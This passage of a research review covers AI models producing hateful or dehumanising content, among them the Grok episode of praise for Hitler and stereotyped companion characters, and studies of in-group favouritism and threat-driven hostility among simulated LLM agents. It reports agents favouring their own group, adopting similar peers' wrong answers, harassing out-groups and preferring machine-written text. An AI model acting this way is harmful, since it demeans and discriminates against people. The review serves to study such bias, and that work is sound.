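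xAI also said that the underlying language model was not the cause. Its explanation is plausible as far as it goes. If the program included extremist posts and told Grok to follow their lead, those posts would have worked much like a persona prompt, even though nobody had asked for a Nazi character. But this explains only why the outburst happened on that day. The model must already have been able to write such posts, and xAI's account doesn't explain why its other safeguards failed to stop them.

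Praise for Hitler is hateful, but it doesn't necessarily describe anyone as less than human. The incident shows that a public chatbot can adopt an extremist role without a user setting one up, but it is little evidence of how often models use dehumanising language.

xAI responded in stages. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that the company was deleting posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It later removed the faulty code and promised to publish Grok's new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*.

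#### Companion and role-play platforms

Problems on companion platforms are usually less public. Claire and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI companion equated being gay with being perverted, and another study that found frequent unsafe responses on AI character platforms. The rate of unsafe responses depended partly on the character's demographic group.

A character can also cause offence without being hostile. In 2023, Meta introduced AI profiles on Instagram and Facebook, including Liv, a Black queer mother who talked about Kwanzaa, collard greens and fried chicken. When the profiles attracted wide attention in 2025, critics called Liv a caricature, and Meta shut the profiles down. Liv stereotyped Black people but did not present them as less than human.

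Some users want stereotyped characters. Claire and colleagues interviewed 12 people in the United States who used AI companions, some of whom expected a companion with an assigned race to show stereotypes. When it didn't, some were pleased and others were disappointed. A company that judged its characters only by user satisfaction might therefore keep the stereotypes.

#### Hateful content in fiction

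A ban on hate speech is harder to apply to fiction than to a bot that posts in its own name, because a novel about a genocide may need a character who calls the victims vermin. Google's filter for PaLM 2, for example, rated text on six dimensions, including whether it was derogatory, toxic or violent, but none covered whether the words were a villain's. Developers could choose how much to block.

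The filter also missed plainly hateful text. Dutta and colleagues used its most permissive setting, which should still have blocked anything very likely to be harmful. Yet nearly 80 per cent of the provoked texts were not rated as dangerous. Google has since strengthened its safeguards.

A better rule would take into account the text's purpose. Engelmann's annotators recognised that reporting an insult differs from making one. A provider could therefore allow a propagandist's speech in a story that shows its consequences. But a user can copy the speech and post it alone as ordinary propaganda, so the provider has to judge how people are likely to use a passage as well as why a character says it.

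Safeguards may also work less well outside English. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* describes tests by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism. All the widely used chatbots tested were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. The tests measured recognition, but a model that fails to recognise a hateful idea may also be more likely to repeat it.

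### How animal insults affect readers

Dehumanising language is usually said to be dangerous because it makes readers see the victims as less human, which weakens their reluctance to harm them. Enock and Over (2023), in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, tested this against a simpler explanation, that such language makes people dislike the group. In an older experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, participants who heard people described as an "animalistic, rotten bunch" treated them more aggressively than participants who heard them praised, so the praise could have caused the difference.

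Enock and Over invented two political parties in an unnamed southern European country. In each of two studies, 208 British adults read ten short quotes about each party, supposedly from members of the public. Most of the quotes were mildly critical. For one party, seven of the ten also called its members rats, snakes, cockroaches or other animals. The researchers varied which party received the insults and which party came first.

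Participants then rated each party's typical member. The first study used 20 character traits, five of each of these kinds:

- desirable and uniquely human, such as "cultured"
- undesirable and uniquely human, such as "corrupt"
- desirable and shared with animals, such as "calm"
- undesirable and shared with animals, such as "stupid"

The second study used 12 emotions, divided the same way. Because each set included good and bad examples of both human and shared qualities, the researchers could distinguish seeing people as less human from simply disliking them.

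The study measured support for harm by asking participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to protest against the party or sign a petition to dissolve it, and how severely they would restrict its funding and use of social media.

| | Character traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Support for harm with animal insults | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Support for harm without them | 47.3 | 42.0 |

The insults raised support for harm by 10.9 points in the first study and 8.6 in the second. They also lowered the insulted party's ratings on desirable qualities and raised them on undesirable ones, whether or not animals share those qualities. For example, participants thought the party less cultured but more corrupt, and both qualities are uniquely human. On average, ratings of uniquely human qualities did not change significantly in either study.

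#### Which change goes with support for harm?

The researchers next tested which change in perception predicted the rise in support for harm. For each participant, they calculated

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{animal}} - H_{\text{control}}, \qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{animal}} - T_{\text{control}}$$

Here $H$ is support for harm and $T$ is the average rating on one kind of quality, such as desirable traits. They then fitted a straight line, $\Delta H = a + b\,\Delta T$, for each kind of quality. In the first study, $b$ was −0.82 for desirable traits. If the insults lowered one participant's ratings on desirable traits by 10 points more than another's, the first participant's support for harm tended to rise by about 8 points more.

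| Change in ratings | Variation in $\Delta H$ explained, traits | Variation in $\Delta H$ explained, emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable qualities | 55% | 31% |
| Undesirable qualities | 48% | 40% |
| Uniquely human qualities | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Qualities shared with animals | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Changes in perceived humanness explained almost nothing. This fits the earlier criticism that many findings of subtle dehumanisation are really findings about dislike.

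One result may still support Haslam's theory. In the first study, ratings of the insulted party rose on traits shared with animals. The undesirable traits in that set included "unrefined", "uncultured" and "unsophisticated", which are close to Haslam's own description of people whom others see as animal-like. Participants may therefore have dehumanised the party, and the test may have missed it because they also thought its members more arrogant and corrupt. But the rise did not predict support for harm, and the second study found no similar effect for emotions.

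The percentages also make the evidence about the cause look stronger than it is. The researchers controlled who read the insults but not how readers' perceptions changed, so they can't rule out that participants who wanted to restrict a party gave it worse ratings to match. The quotes without animals contained no other insults, so calling the party's members crooks or idiots might have raised support for harm just as much. The experiments therefore show that adding animal insults to mild criticism makes it more damaging, but not that animal insults are worse than other insults.

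### What this implies for machine-written text

The experiments' results don't seem to depend on who wrote the quotes. Participants saw a few short sentences from unnamed people, which a language model could easily write. Readers who took such sentences for the views of ordinary voters would probably react in much the same way, even if no one behind the text hated the party. Fake public comments are therefore a more direct worry than a private story.

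Readers of role-play know that a character is speaking, and they have often asked for the scene. They may discount a villain's insults or even sympathise more with the victims. They may also come to share the outlook of a character they enjoy. Enock and Over did not test fiction or machine authorship. An experiment could present the same insults to different groups of readers as a voter's opinion, a chatbot's opinion or a villain's lines, then compare the groups' support for harm.

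The results also affect what a safety filter should detect. If insults harm a group by making it seem undesirable, a filter that blocks only animal words would miss much of the danger, because a model could still call the same people corrupt and treacherous. A comparison can also be dehumanising without being openly insulting, like the sentence describing the Tarrins as loyal creatures in need of an owner. The experiments used only contemptuous animal names, so they don't show how readers respond to this kind of condescension, or to descriptions of people as objects or machines.

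The size of the effect outside the laboratory is equally uncertain. It could be smaller, because participants had no earlier opinion of the invented parties, whereas most readers already have views about real ethnic or religious groups that a few sentences might hardly change. It could also be larger, because participants finished the first study in about 12 minutes, while someone may talk to the same companion every day for months. The questions also covered only political and financial penalties, so the answers can't show whether the insults would make anyone more willing to support violence.

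## Do simulated agents favour their own group?

When models act as agents, researchers can count what the agents give to each group instead of scoring what they write. Tajfel's schoolboys knew only a group label. Simulated agents can also interact over many rounds, so their favouritism may come from the label, from that history, or from both.

### Twenty agents with arbitrary labels

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) simulated societies of 20 agents, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon. All the agents in a society ran on the same model, one of six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On each of 500 turns, the program picked one agent and gave it a random partner. The agent could compliment, cooperate with or criticise its partner, offer it an alliance, gossip about someone else, or stay neutral.

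The program kept a score from 0 to 1 for each agent's trust in every other agent. All scores started at 0.5 and changed by fixed rules. For example, a compliment added 0.15 to both agents' trust in each other, while a neutral response added nothing. Lee measured bias as an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group.

| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, cooperation rationed |
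|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

No model showed bias when labels were hidden. Lee compares this with the finding that people discriminate only when they are thinking about a group membership. But an agent in this condition never saw its partner's label, so it couldn't have favoured its own group. The result confirms little more than that the simulation doesn't produce a gap by itself.

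When labels were visible, the agents complimented members of their own group more and stayed neutral more often towards outsiders, which looks like in-group favouritism. In Llama, the share of compliments was 11.9 percentage points higher towards the in-group. Criticism and gossip did not increase in any model, so an auditor who only counted types of action would miss the bias. In Falcon, the bias appeared as lower trust in outsiders. Trust between groups fell to 0.624, while average trust within groups was 0.670, about the same as with hidden labels.

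Every prompt also listed the agent's current trust scores, so early choices could influence later ones. Lee describes this as a loop in which small differences compound, and the gap was still growing at turn 500. But a constant bias would widen the gap even without a loop. There are 190 possible pairs among 20 agents, so over 500 turns each pair met about 2.6 times on average. In Qwen3, a meeting within a group raised trust by an average of 0.054 more than a meeting between groups. Adding up that difference gives a gap of 2.6 × 0.054 ≈ 0.14, which is more than the 0.10 that Lee observed. (Trust can't rise above 1, which may explain the shortfall.) These figures therefore don't show that the agents became more biased over time.

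In the third condition, an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns. Bias was lower in all six models, although only slightly in Falcon and Gemma, whereas realistic conflict theory predicts more bias when something valuable is scarce. Part of the fall may have occurred simply because rationing removes some of the actions that build trust. That can't explain the result for Llama, which hardly ever used those actions but whose surplus of in-group compliments still fell from 11.9 to 5.3 points. Unlike the boys in Sherif's camps, the groups weren't competing for a prize, so this is a weak test of the theory.

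One Qwen3 agent in Lee's study said it stayed neutral towards an outsider because they came from rival groups, although the instructions described no rivalry. The model seems to have drawn on a familiar story about what two named groups are like. But when Lee told the agents that the groups were in competition, the gap shrank in four of the six models, partly because three of them then complimented almost everyone.

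### Does the label matter when giving has a cost?

Lee's agents saw labels and built up a history at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the two in about 4,400 small societies, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent kept a log of the points it had given and received, with everyone's name and group.

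Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, again between one candidate from each group. Chen varied whether the agent could see its log and whether it could see the group labels. Favouritism, F, is the number of points for the in-group candidate minus the number for the out-group candidate. The two effects are

$$\text{label effect} = F_{\text{label, no history}} - F_{\text{no label, no history}}$$

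$$\text{history effect} = F_{\text{label, history}} - F_{\text{label, no history}}$$

Chen ran this core experiment in two versions. In one, the agent had to give away all ten points. In the other, it could keep points for itself, so giving more away left it with fewer. According to Chen, every published minimal-group study of language models used a task like the first, where the agent loses nothing by being generous. These studies include a later paper by Lee, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, which reports in-group favouritism in a single allocation between arbitrary groups.

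In the free version, GPT-4.1-mini had a label effect of 6.2 points. If it splits the points evenly without labels, that means it gave about 8.1 to its own group's candidate and 1.9 to the other. Ten rounds of history added 0.4 points, which Chen could not distinguish from zero. When the agent could keep points, the label effect fell to 1.8 and the history effect rose to 3.8, so whether labels or history appears to matter more depends on the version used.

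| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
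| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The small history effects in the free version are partly a ceiling effect. GPT-5.6 Terra already gave nearly everything to its own group because of the label, so history could add little. The large label effects seem to depend on how the task is set up. When Chen deleted the sentence telling the agent that it would receive nothing either way, the share of ten-to-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. These splits disappeared when the agent could keep points. An agent that has nothing at stake and sees only two labelled recipients may favour its own group because that seems to be what the task is about.

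Chen's comparison in points exaggerates the contrast. An agent that keeps four points has only six to share, so its favouritism can't exceed 6. Most models were more generous with history. Without it, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points on average, depending on the model, and with it most kept less than 3. If an agent gives 4 points to its own side and 2 to the other, and later gives 6 and 3, its favouritism rises from 2 to 3, although the in-group's share is two-thirds both times. Greater generosity can't fully explain the contrast, because several models went on to give the in-group every point they gave away. Still, shares would have been a better measure than points for comparing the two versions.

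The history effect also extended to strangers. When two newcomers joined, identified only by a group label, GPT-4.1-mini favoured the one from its own group by 3.5 points more than it did without a history. The effect grew with the number of rounds, although in GPT-5.6 Terra it was close to its limit after two rounds.

GPT-4.1-mini's result depends on the prompt's wording, however. Its history effect fell from 3.8 points to about zero when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose. The finding is much more reliable for nine stronger models, which kept a history effect above 2 points under all four wordings that Chen tried.

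Some models also refuse the task. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b refused a minimal-group allocation in 23.8 per cent of trials with no persona, but in only about 2 per cent with an agreeable or disagreeable one. An average over the remaining answers excludes the trials in which the model refused to divide anything by group, so a persona can change the result just by making refusals less common.

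### Scripted histories

A history effect could mean that agents grow attached to their group, or that they copy what they have seen. To tell these apart, Chen replaced the live rounds with invented logs. In the first, each group favoured itself; in the second, everyone split the points evenly; and in the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group again favoured itself, but the particular in-group candidate had always been stingy to the agent and the out-group candidate had always been generous. The table shows favouritism in the costly version with labels hidden.

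| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
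| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After an even-handed history, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in every model. After a history in which their own group had given more to the out-group, agents did the same, so favouritism was negative in every model. An agent with a fixed preference for its own side would not behave like this. Chen concludes that the history effect comes from agents conforming to the behaviour they observe and using the group label to extend it to strangers.

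The last column shows when an individual's record outweighs the group's. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models rewarded the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the stingy insider. Visible labels moved some mid-sized models back towards favouring their own group. GPT-4.1, for example, went from −1.6 to 0.5.

#### The alias control

In the live societies, favouritism often survived when Chen hid the candidates' labels. The log still listed each peer's name and group, so an agent choosing between A7 and A2 could look up which of them was in its own group. To test whether agents were doing this or had a lasting bias towards their group, Chen gave the same two candidates new names. Favouritism then fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when labels were hidden, but the new names made no difference in 11 of them when labels were visible.

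The remaining favouritism therefore mostly reflected agents recognising individuals. Chen attributes the mistaken reading to Lee's first paper, but this doesn't quite fit, because Lee found no bias when labels were hidden. Lee's claim about invisible bias was about counts of action types.

### Models that split evenly

Three of the newest models in the study hardly favoured either group in live play. GPT-6 Astra split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved similarly. All three would look unbiased on a standard minimal-group test.

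After seeing a scripted history in which two groups favoured themselves, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points and Sonnet by 5.7, about as much as GPT-4.1-mini. Astra's fairness in live play seems to have sustained itself, because every agent opened with an even split, saw the others being fair, and continued. When Chen showed Astra only its own past favouritism, the effect was 0.2 points, and when it saw only the behaviour of others, the effect was 5.0. Others' behaviour also influenced Sonnet more than its own did, but the difference was smaller (3.6 points against 1.6).

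Opus, by contrast, copied its group's generosity towards the out-group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own. It favoured its own group by only 0.8 points after the same biased history, but gave the out-group 3.2 points more when its own group had done so. It also rewarded the generous outsider. This asymmetry may be a result of its training, though Chen's experiments can't show where it comes from.

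All the agents in a society ran on one model, which probably matters a great deal for Astra and Sonnet. These models copy biased behaviour from other agents, so their even split might not last if a few agents from a more partisan model joined them. A company that tested Astra only among copies of itself would miss this.

### Which human patterns appeared?

Chen wrote more episodes into the logs and compared the results with published findings about people. No human participants played the same game, so Chen could compare only the patterns, not the size of the effects.

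The agents showed several familiar patterns. When two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds and the rest went along, its reported identification with the group turned negative in all fifteen OpenAI models. A member's cheating lowered the agents' reported pride in every model, while a member's success raised it in only eight. The drop lasted longer than the rise, which had faded three rounds later in all but Astra. If the group condemned the cheat, agents running on stronger models regained much of their identification with the group. The history effect was also larger for members of a minority of three (5.8 points) than for members of a majority of nine (4.3 points).

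After mistreatment within the group, a public reprimand from the other members did the most to restore favouritism towards the group. Fifteen uneventful rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism was 2.3 points if nobody had responded to the mistreatment, 6.1 if the offenders had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points and 9.3 if the other members had reprimanded them. Chen's account predicts this order, since a reprimand is the clearest evidence of what the group as a whole approves of.

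Other patterns did not appear. People often judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. The agents gave few points to cheats from either group, but several models were more lenient to cheats from their own. Social identity theory also predicts that members of a poor group will try to join a richer one if they can. Chen offered agents a free change of group 2,304 times. Eight models never accepted, and six accepted at most a tenth of the offers. Agents in poor groups also rarely accepted. However, GPT-4o accepted 93 per cent of invitations from the richer group.

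One member's generosity did not improve how agents treated the rest of the group either. Agents rewarded the winner who shared a prize and treated everyone else as before. Chen had expected the others to benefit too, because sharing a prize adds to what the group has visibly done. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour rather than from a single act. This explanation is reasonable, but Chen proposed it after the prediction had failed.

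### Similar personas as groups

An agent may also favour those who resemble it without any group label. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave an agent a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer, and had it answer multiple-choice questions. It then saw answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona, and could change its mind. When both peers were wrong, the researchers calculated the "tribe coefficient":

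$$TC = P(\text{adopts the similar peer's error}) - P(\text{adopts the dissimilar peer's error})$$

The results include only cases in which the agent had first answered correctly on its own. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, GPT-4o's coefficient rose from 4.3 percentage points when the peers differed little in their similarity to the agent to 20.8 when they differed most. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0 to 35.5.

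GPT-4o also gained little from dissimilar peers' correct answers. At the largest difference in similarity, it got 52.8 per cent right when both peers were wrong, 58.0 per cent when only the dissimilar peer was right, and 87.0 per cent when only the similar peer was right. The preference for similar peers was weaker when only one peer answered. GPT-4o then adopted 38.3 per cent of wrong answers from similar peers and still adopted 30.8 per cent from dissimilar ones.

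Lei and colleagues interpret the results as loyalty overriding truth, but a persona can also carry information about expertise. Their sample prompt places a software engineer between a data scientist and an artist who values intuition over technical analysis. Trusting the data scientist on a mathematics question is sensible, and a person who knew nothing else would probably do the same. Hiding the personas brought the coefficient close to zero, which shows that the agent used them, but not whether it treated them as signs of belonging or of competence. A better test would give technical questions to an agent with an artist's persona and check whether it still preferred its fellow artist.

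The bias tended to be larger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the coefficient. That fits either interpretation, since someone who doesn't know the answer has more reason to rely on who is speaking. Simply telling the model to judge answers by correctness and ignore similarity reduced the bias more than either of two longer procedures, in which it had to argue both sides or consult imaginary advisers.

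This experiment is closer to Deschrijver and Ramsey's studies than to Tajfel's. Deschrijver and Ramsey found that people gave more to someone who had made the same choice as them. The agents in this experiment resembled each other to different degrees but were not divided into groups, and their bias rose with resemblance rather than depending on group membership.

#### Demographic personas

Shared demographic identities seem to work similarly. Lei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiayi Li, Xiao Liu and Yansong Feng, *From Single to Societal*, in which agents trusted and conformed more to peers with the same persona. But unlike an arbitrary label, an identity such as a nationality or a religion also carries stereotypes. In the empathy experiment by Hou and colleagues, characters of every group predicted the weakest emotions in Asian writers, so a stereotype could outweigh the effect of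 a shared identity. A team of agents with demographic personas could therefore all favour the same group, whether or not they belonged to it.

Unequal treatment can also develop without loyalty or stereotypes. An agent that hands out tasks may get a good result the first time it picks someone from one group, keep choosing that group, and never learn that other groups are just as capable. Anyone who measured only the final distribution of tasks would mistake this for favouritism.

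### Humans and other models as the out-group

If agents favour their own kind, they might treat other AI agents as "us" and people as "them". Wang and colleagues tested this with 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent chose one of 13 columns in a matrix, and lower-numbered columns favoured the first of two recipients. In one matrix, the middle column gives 12 points to each recipient, while column 4 gives 15 to the first and 9 to the second.

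When both recipients came from the same group, the agents' choices averaged about 6.9, close to the middle. When the first recipient was from the agent's own group and the second from the other, the average fell to 4.2. In another matrix, where a gain for the insider generally meant a loss half as large for the outsider, it fell to 2.8. The researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The averages returned to between 6.7 and 7.0 in all three matrices, and the bias was no longer detectable.

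Wang and colleagues suggest that models absorb group bias from human text but also learn a norm of treating people fairly, which takes effect when they believe that a human is involved. The result is only partly reassuring, because the agents' profiles described them as pupils at a school and nothing made "AI" their in-group. It is also odd for a character who is supposed to be a schoolchild to be told that the other pupils are human. The experiment is better evidence that the word "human" removed the bias from this task than of how an agent that knows it is an AI would treat people.

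The agents also had nothing to lose in the task, because they allocated no points to themselves. In Chen's experiments, the label effect in the same model fell from 2.7 points to 1.5 when giving required a sacrifice. Wang and colleagues' task couldn't test whether agents would still be fair to humans when fairness left the agents worse off, which is the more important question in practice.

Other models are a more realistic out-group, because companies increasingly combine agents from different developers. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) put agents from different model families in teams that succeeded or failed together, and labelled each agent with a family name in the prompt. Agents cooperated less when they were labelled. The researchers sometimes gave an agent the wrong label, which let them trace the drop to the names rather than to real differences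 between the models. A developer could therefore remove this source of division by leaving the names out.

Hiding names may not prevent favouritism if models recognise one another's style. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Walter Laurito and colleagues found that language models favour text written by language models. This preference could put people at a disadvantage even if the models have no idea of "us" and "them", just as a reader may prefer a familiar style without knowing who wrote it.

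### From a biased agent to a divided society

A small bias in each agent is neither necessary nor sufficient to divide a society. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this with simulated populations of 100 simple learning programs, not language models. Each program holds yes-or-no opinions on a list of issues and a level of trust in every other program. When a program receives another's opinion, it trusts the sender more if they agree. It also shifts its own opinion towards the sender's if it trusts the sender, and away if it doesn't.

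The researchers gave every program one of two arbitrary labels and added a bias to some of them. If $h$ is how strongly the listener agrees with a message, a biased listener acts as if its agreement were

$$h' = h + b\,\kappa_r\kappa_e$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the bias, and $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_e$ are the labels of the listener and the speaker, each coded as +1 or −1. Their product is 1 if the two share a label and −1 if they don't. Suppose $b = 0.5$ and the listener mildly agrees with a message ($h = 0.3$). The message counts as 0.8 if it comes from a member of the listener's own group, but as −0.2 if it comes from an outsider, so an outsider's message lowers the listener's trust even though the two agree.

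When the bias was weak or rare, the population still split into two hostile camps, but the camps were unrelated to the labels. When the bias was stronger or more common, trust and opinion both divided by label. When it was very strong, trust divided by label regardless of opinion. Testing agents one at a time could detect the bias but not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

Caticha and colleagues also tested whether a language model updates its opinion and trust as their equations assume. Its opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7 per cent of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86.0 per cent of 712. This supports the equations for a single exchange, but it doesn't show that a hundred language models would form the same camps, especially as agents like Astra may start with a convention of fairness that the simple programs lack.

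### Acquired identity or conformity?

Lee argues that models have learned the dynamics of group identity from human text and show them as soon as a group label appears. Chen argues that agents have no attachment to a group and just copy what they have seen its members do. The scripted histories best support Chen, because agents with a real attachment should not come to prefer the other group after ten rounds.

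Agents' choices after a change of group point the same way. When Chen moved agents to a new group and had them choose between strangers, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the new label over the old one. GPT-5.6 Terra did so by 9.8 points, although most of its agents still said that they preferred their old group. This mismatch between stated preferences and allocations is a reason to be cautious about the reported identification in the betrayal and pride experiments too.

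Conformity doesn't explain the whole effect, because most of the models still had a label effect of about 2 points in the costly version with no history, when they had seen nobody do anything. They may have been acting as they expect group members to act, based on what they have read, which would be closer to Lee's account than to Chen's. Whether they recall the published experiments is a separate question. The two readings also overlap. Social psychologists expect people who identify with a group to adopt its norms, so identity theory allows for an agent that copies its own group. But the agents lack the desire for their own group to come out ahead, which is also part of the theory.

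A third possibility, which Chen's design does not rule out, is that agents were returning favours. An agent's log consisted mainly of its own gifts and the gifts other agents had made when it was one of the two candidates. An agent whose group favoured itself had therefore received more from insiders, and one whose group favoured the other side had received less from them. Giving more to those who gave more would produce much of the same pattern. Astra, which Chen calls a pure conformist, responded to others' past behaviour but not its own and rewarded the generous outsider, which also fits an agent that returns favours. Reciprocity towards individuals can't explain the favouritism towards strangers, but an agent could extend reciprocity to others with the same group label, just as it could extend a norm.

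An experiment could separate conformity from reciprocity by letting an agent watch members of its group favour one another while receiving nothing itself. A conformist would still favour the group, but an agent that returns favours would not. A public norm of fairness should be enough to prevent favouritism in conformists, while agents that return favours would also need to receive fair treatment from the other group.

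## When do simulated agents become hostile to another group?

In the points-sharing games, agents could treat outsiders badly only by giving them fewer points. Lee's agents could also criticise outsiders, but seeing group labels did not make them do so more often. A label alone therefore seems to produce favouritism without much hostility. Threat theory predicts hostility when one group seems to endanger another's material interests (realistic threat) or values (symbolic threat). The most detailed test of this theory with simulated agents varied the two kinds of threat separately.

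### A town under threat

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 simulations of a virtual town with 25 agents. All the agents ran on Mistral Small, an instruction-tuned model with 24 billion parameters, and each had a persona with an age, a job and a personality. The program split them at random into Group A and Group B, one with 12 members and the other with 13. The researchers told each agent only which group it belonged to and that another group existed. Over three simulated days, the agents made plans, moved around the town and talked to whomever they met.

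The researchers combined the two kinds of threat into four conditions and ran each ten times. The program kept adding four short statements to what every agent perceived and remembered. Two were about physical and economic threat from the other group, and two about threats to the agent's values and traditions. The researchers worded each statement to assert or deny that the agent strongly felt that threat, depending on the condition. They changed nothing else, so neither group had more reason to fear the other in one condition than in another.

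A larger Mistral model then classified logged actions towards the other group as hostile or not. Hostile acts included verbal attacks, threats and harassment as well as violence. In one example, an agent arrived late at a discussion, interrupted it and shouted about his plan to dismantle Group B. A separate classifier checked conversations for hateful language. To measure attitudes, the program copied an agent's current state and gave the copy questionnaire items, so the questions could not influence the agent's later actions.

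### How much did threat increase hostility?

The researchers estimated how each threat changed an agent's hourly rate of hostile acts:

$$\ln(\text{rate}) = \beta_0 + \beta_R R + \beta_S S + \beta_{RS}\,RS + \ldots$$

$R$ and $S$ stand for realistic and symbolic threat. The remaining terms are time and the agent's hostile acts and peaceful contact with the other group in the previous hour. The coefficient was 0.33 for realistic threat, 0.16 for symbolic threat and −0.15 for their interaction. When both threats were present, the interaction almost cancelled the effect of symbolic threat, so hostility was about as high as with realistic threat alone.

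Converting these coefficients into rates requires the numbers the researchers used for "threat" and "no threat", which the paper does not give. If they used 1 and 0, realistic threat alone raised the rate by 39 per cent ($e^{0.33} \approx 1.39$). If they used +1 and −1, the three terms add up to 0.33 − 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.32 with realistic threat alone and to −0.33 − 0.16 − 0.15 = −0.64 with no threat. The difference of 0.96 makes the rate 2.6 times as high ($e^{0.96} \approx 2.6$). The table shows rates relative to the no-threat condition under both assumptions.

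| Condition | Hostile acts (0 and 1) | Hostile acts (−1 and +1) | Hateful language (0 and 1) | Hateful language (−1 and +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Symbolic only | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Realistic only | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 12.4 |
| Both | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 17.8 |

The two threats are probably coded as −1 and +1, because the paper reports a standard error of 0.06 for each threat and for their interaction. In a balanced experiment, coding them as 0 and 1 would make the interaction's standard error about 1.4 times as large as the other two. The coding isn't certain, though, because a separate check on how threatened the agents felt clearly uses 0 and 1.

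Hostile acts may be rare even at a rate 2.6 times as high. If the researchers also centred their other predictors, their model of the whole town implies an average of about one hostile act per 1,000 actions, while their model of individual agents implies about one per 19,000 for a typical agent. This gap suggests that a few agents committed most of the hostile acts. Realistic threat had a correlation of only 0.05 with agents' average rates of hostile acts, so other differences between agents, such as their personas, probably mattered much more.

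Hostility peaked early and then declined, although the threat statements continued. In a pilot whose prompts stressed the importance of the group and its values, realistic threat had a smaller coefficient (0.11) and symbolic threat had no significant effect. These results are surprising if the agents' hostility comes from attachment to their group.

### Words, attitudes and acts

Threat increased hateful language (with coefficients of 0.98 for realistic threat and 0.46 for symbolic threat) much more than it increased hostile acts. The interaction between the two threats was again negative (−0.28), but too small to cancel the effect of symbolic threat. Agents under both threats therefore used more hateful language than agents under realistic threat alone, although their actions were hardly more hostile.

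The attitude questions also measured dehumanisation. Agents rated whether members of a group often seemed "primitive and uncivilized" and whether they seemed "cold and mechanical", which correspond to Haslam's animalistic and mechanistic forms. In a second set of simulations, reported in the supplement, the coefficients were 0.40 for realistic threat, 0.21 for symbolic threat and 0.20 for the interaction. Whichever coding the researchers used, the positive interaction means that the two threats together raised dehumanisation by more than the sum of their separate effects. If they coded absent and present threats as −1 and +1, symbolic threat alone had almost no effect (0.02), realistic threat alone raised the ratings by 0.40, and both together raised them by 1.22. These figures are probably in standard deviations, because the model's intercept is close to zero even though the original scale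 ran from 1 to 7.

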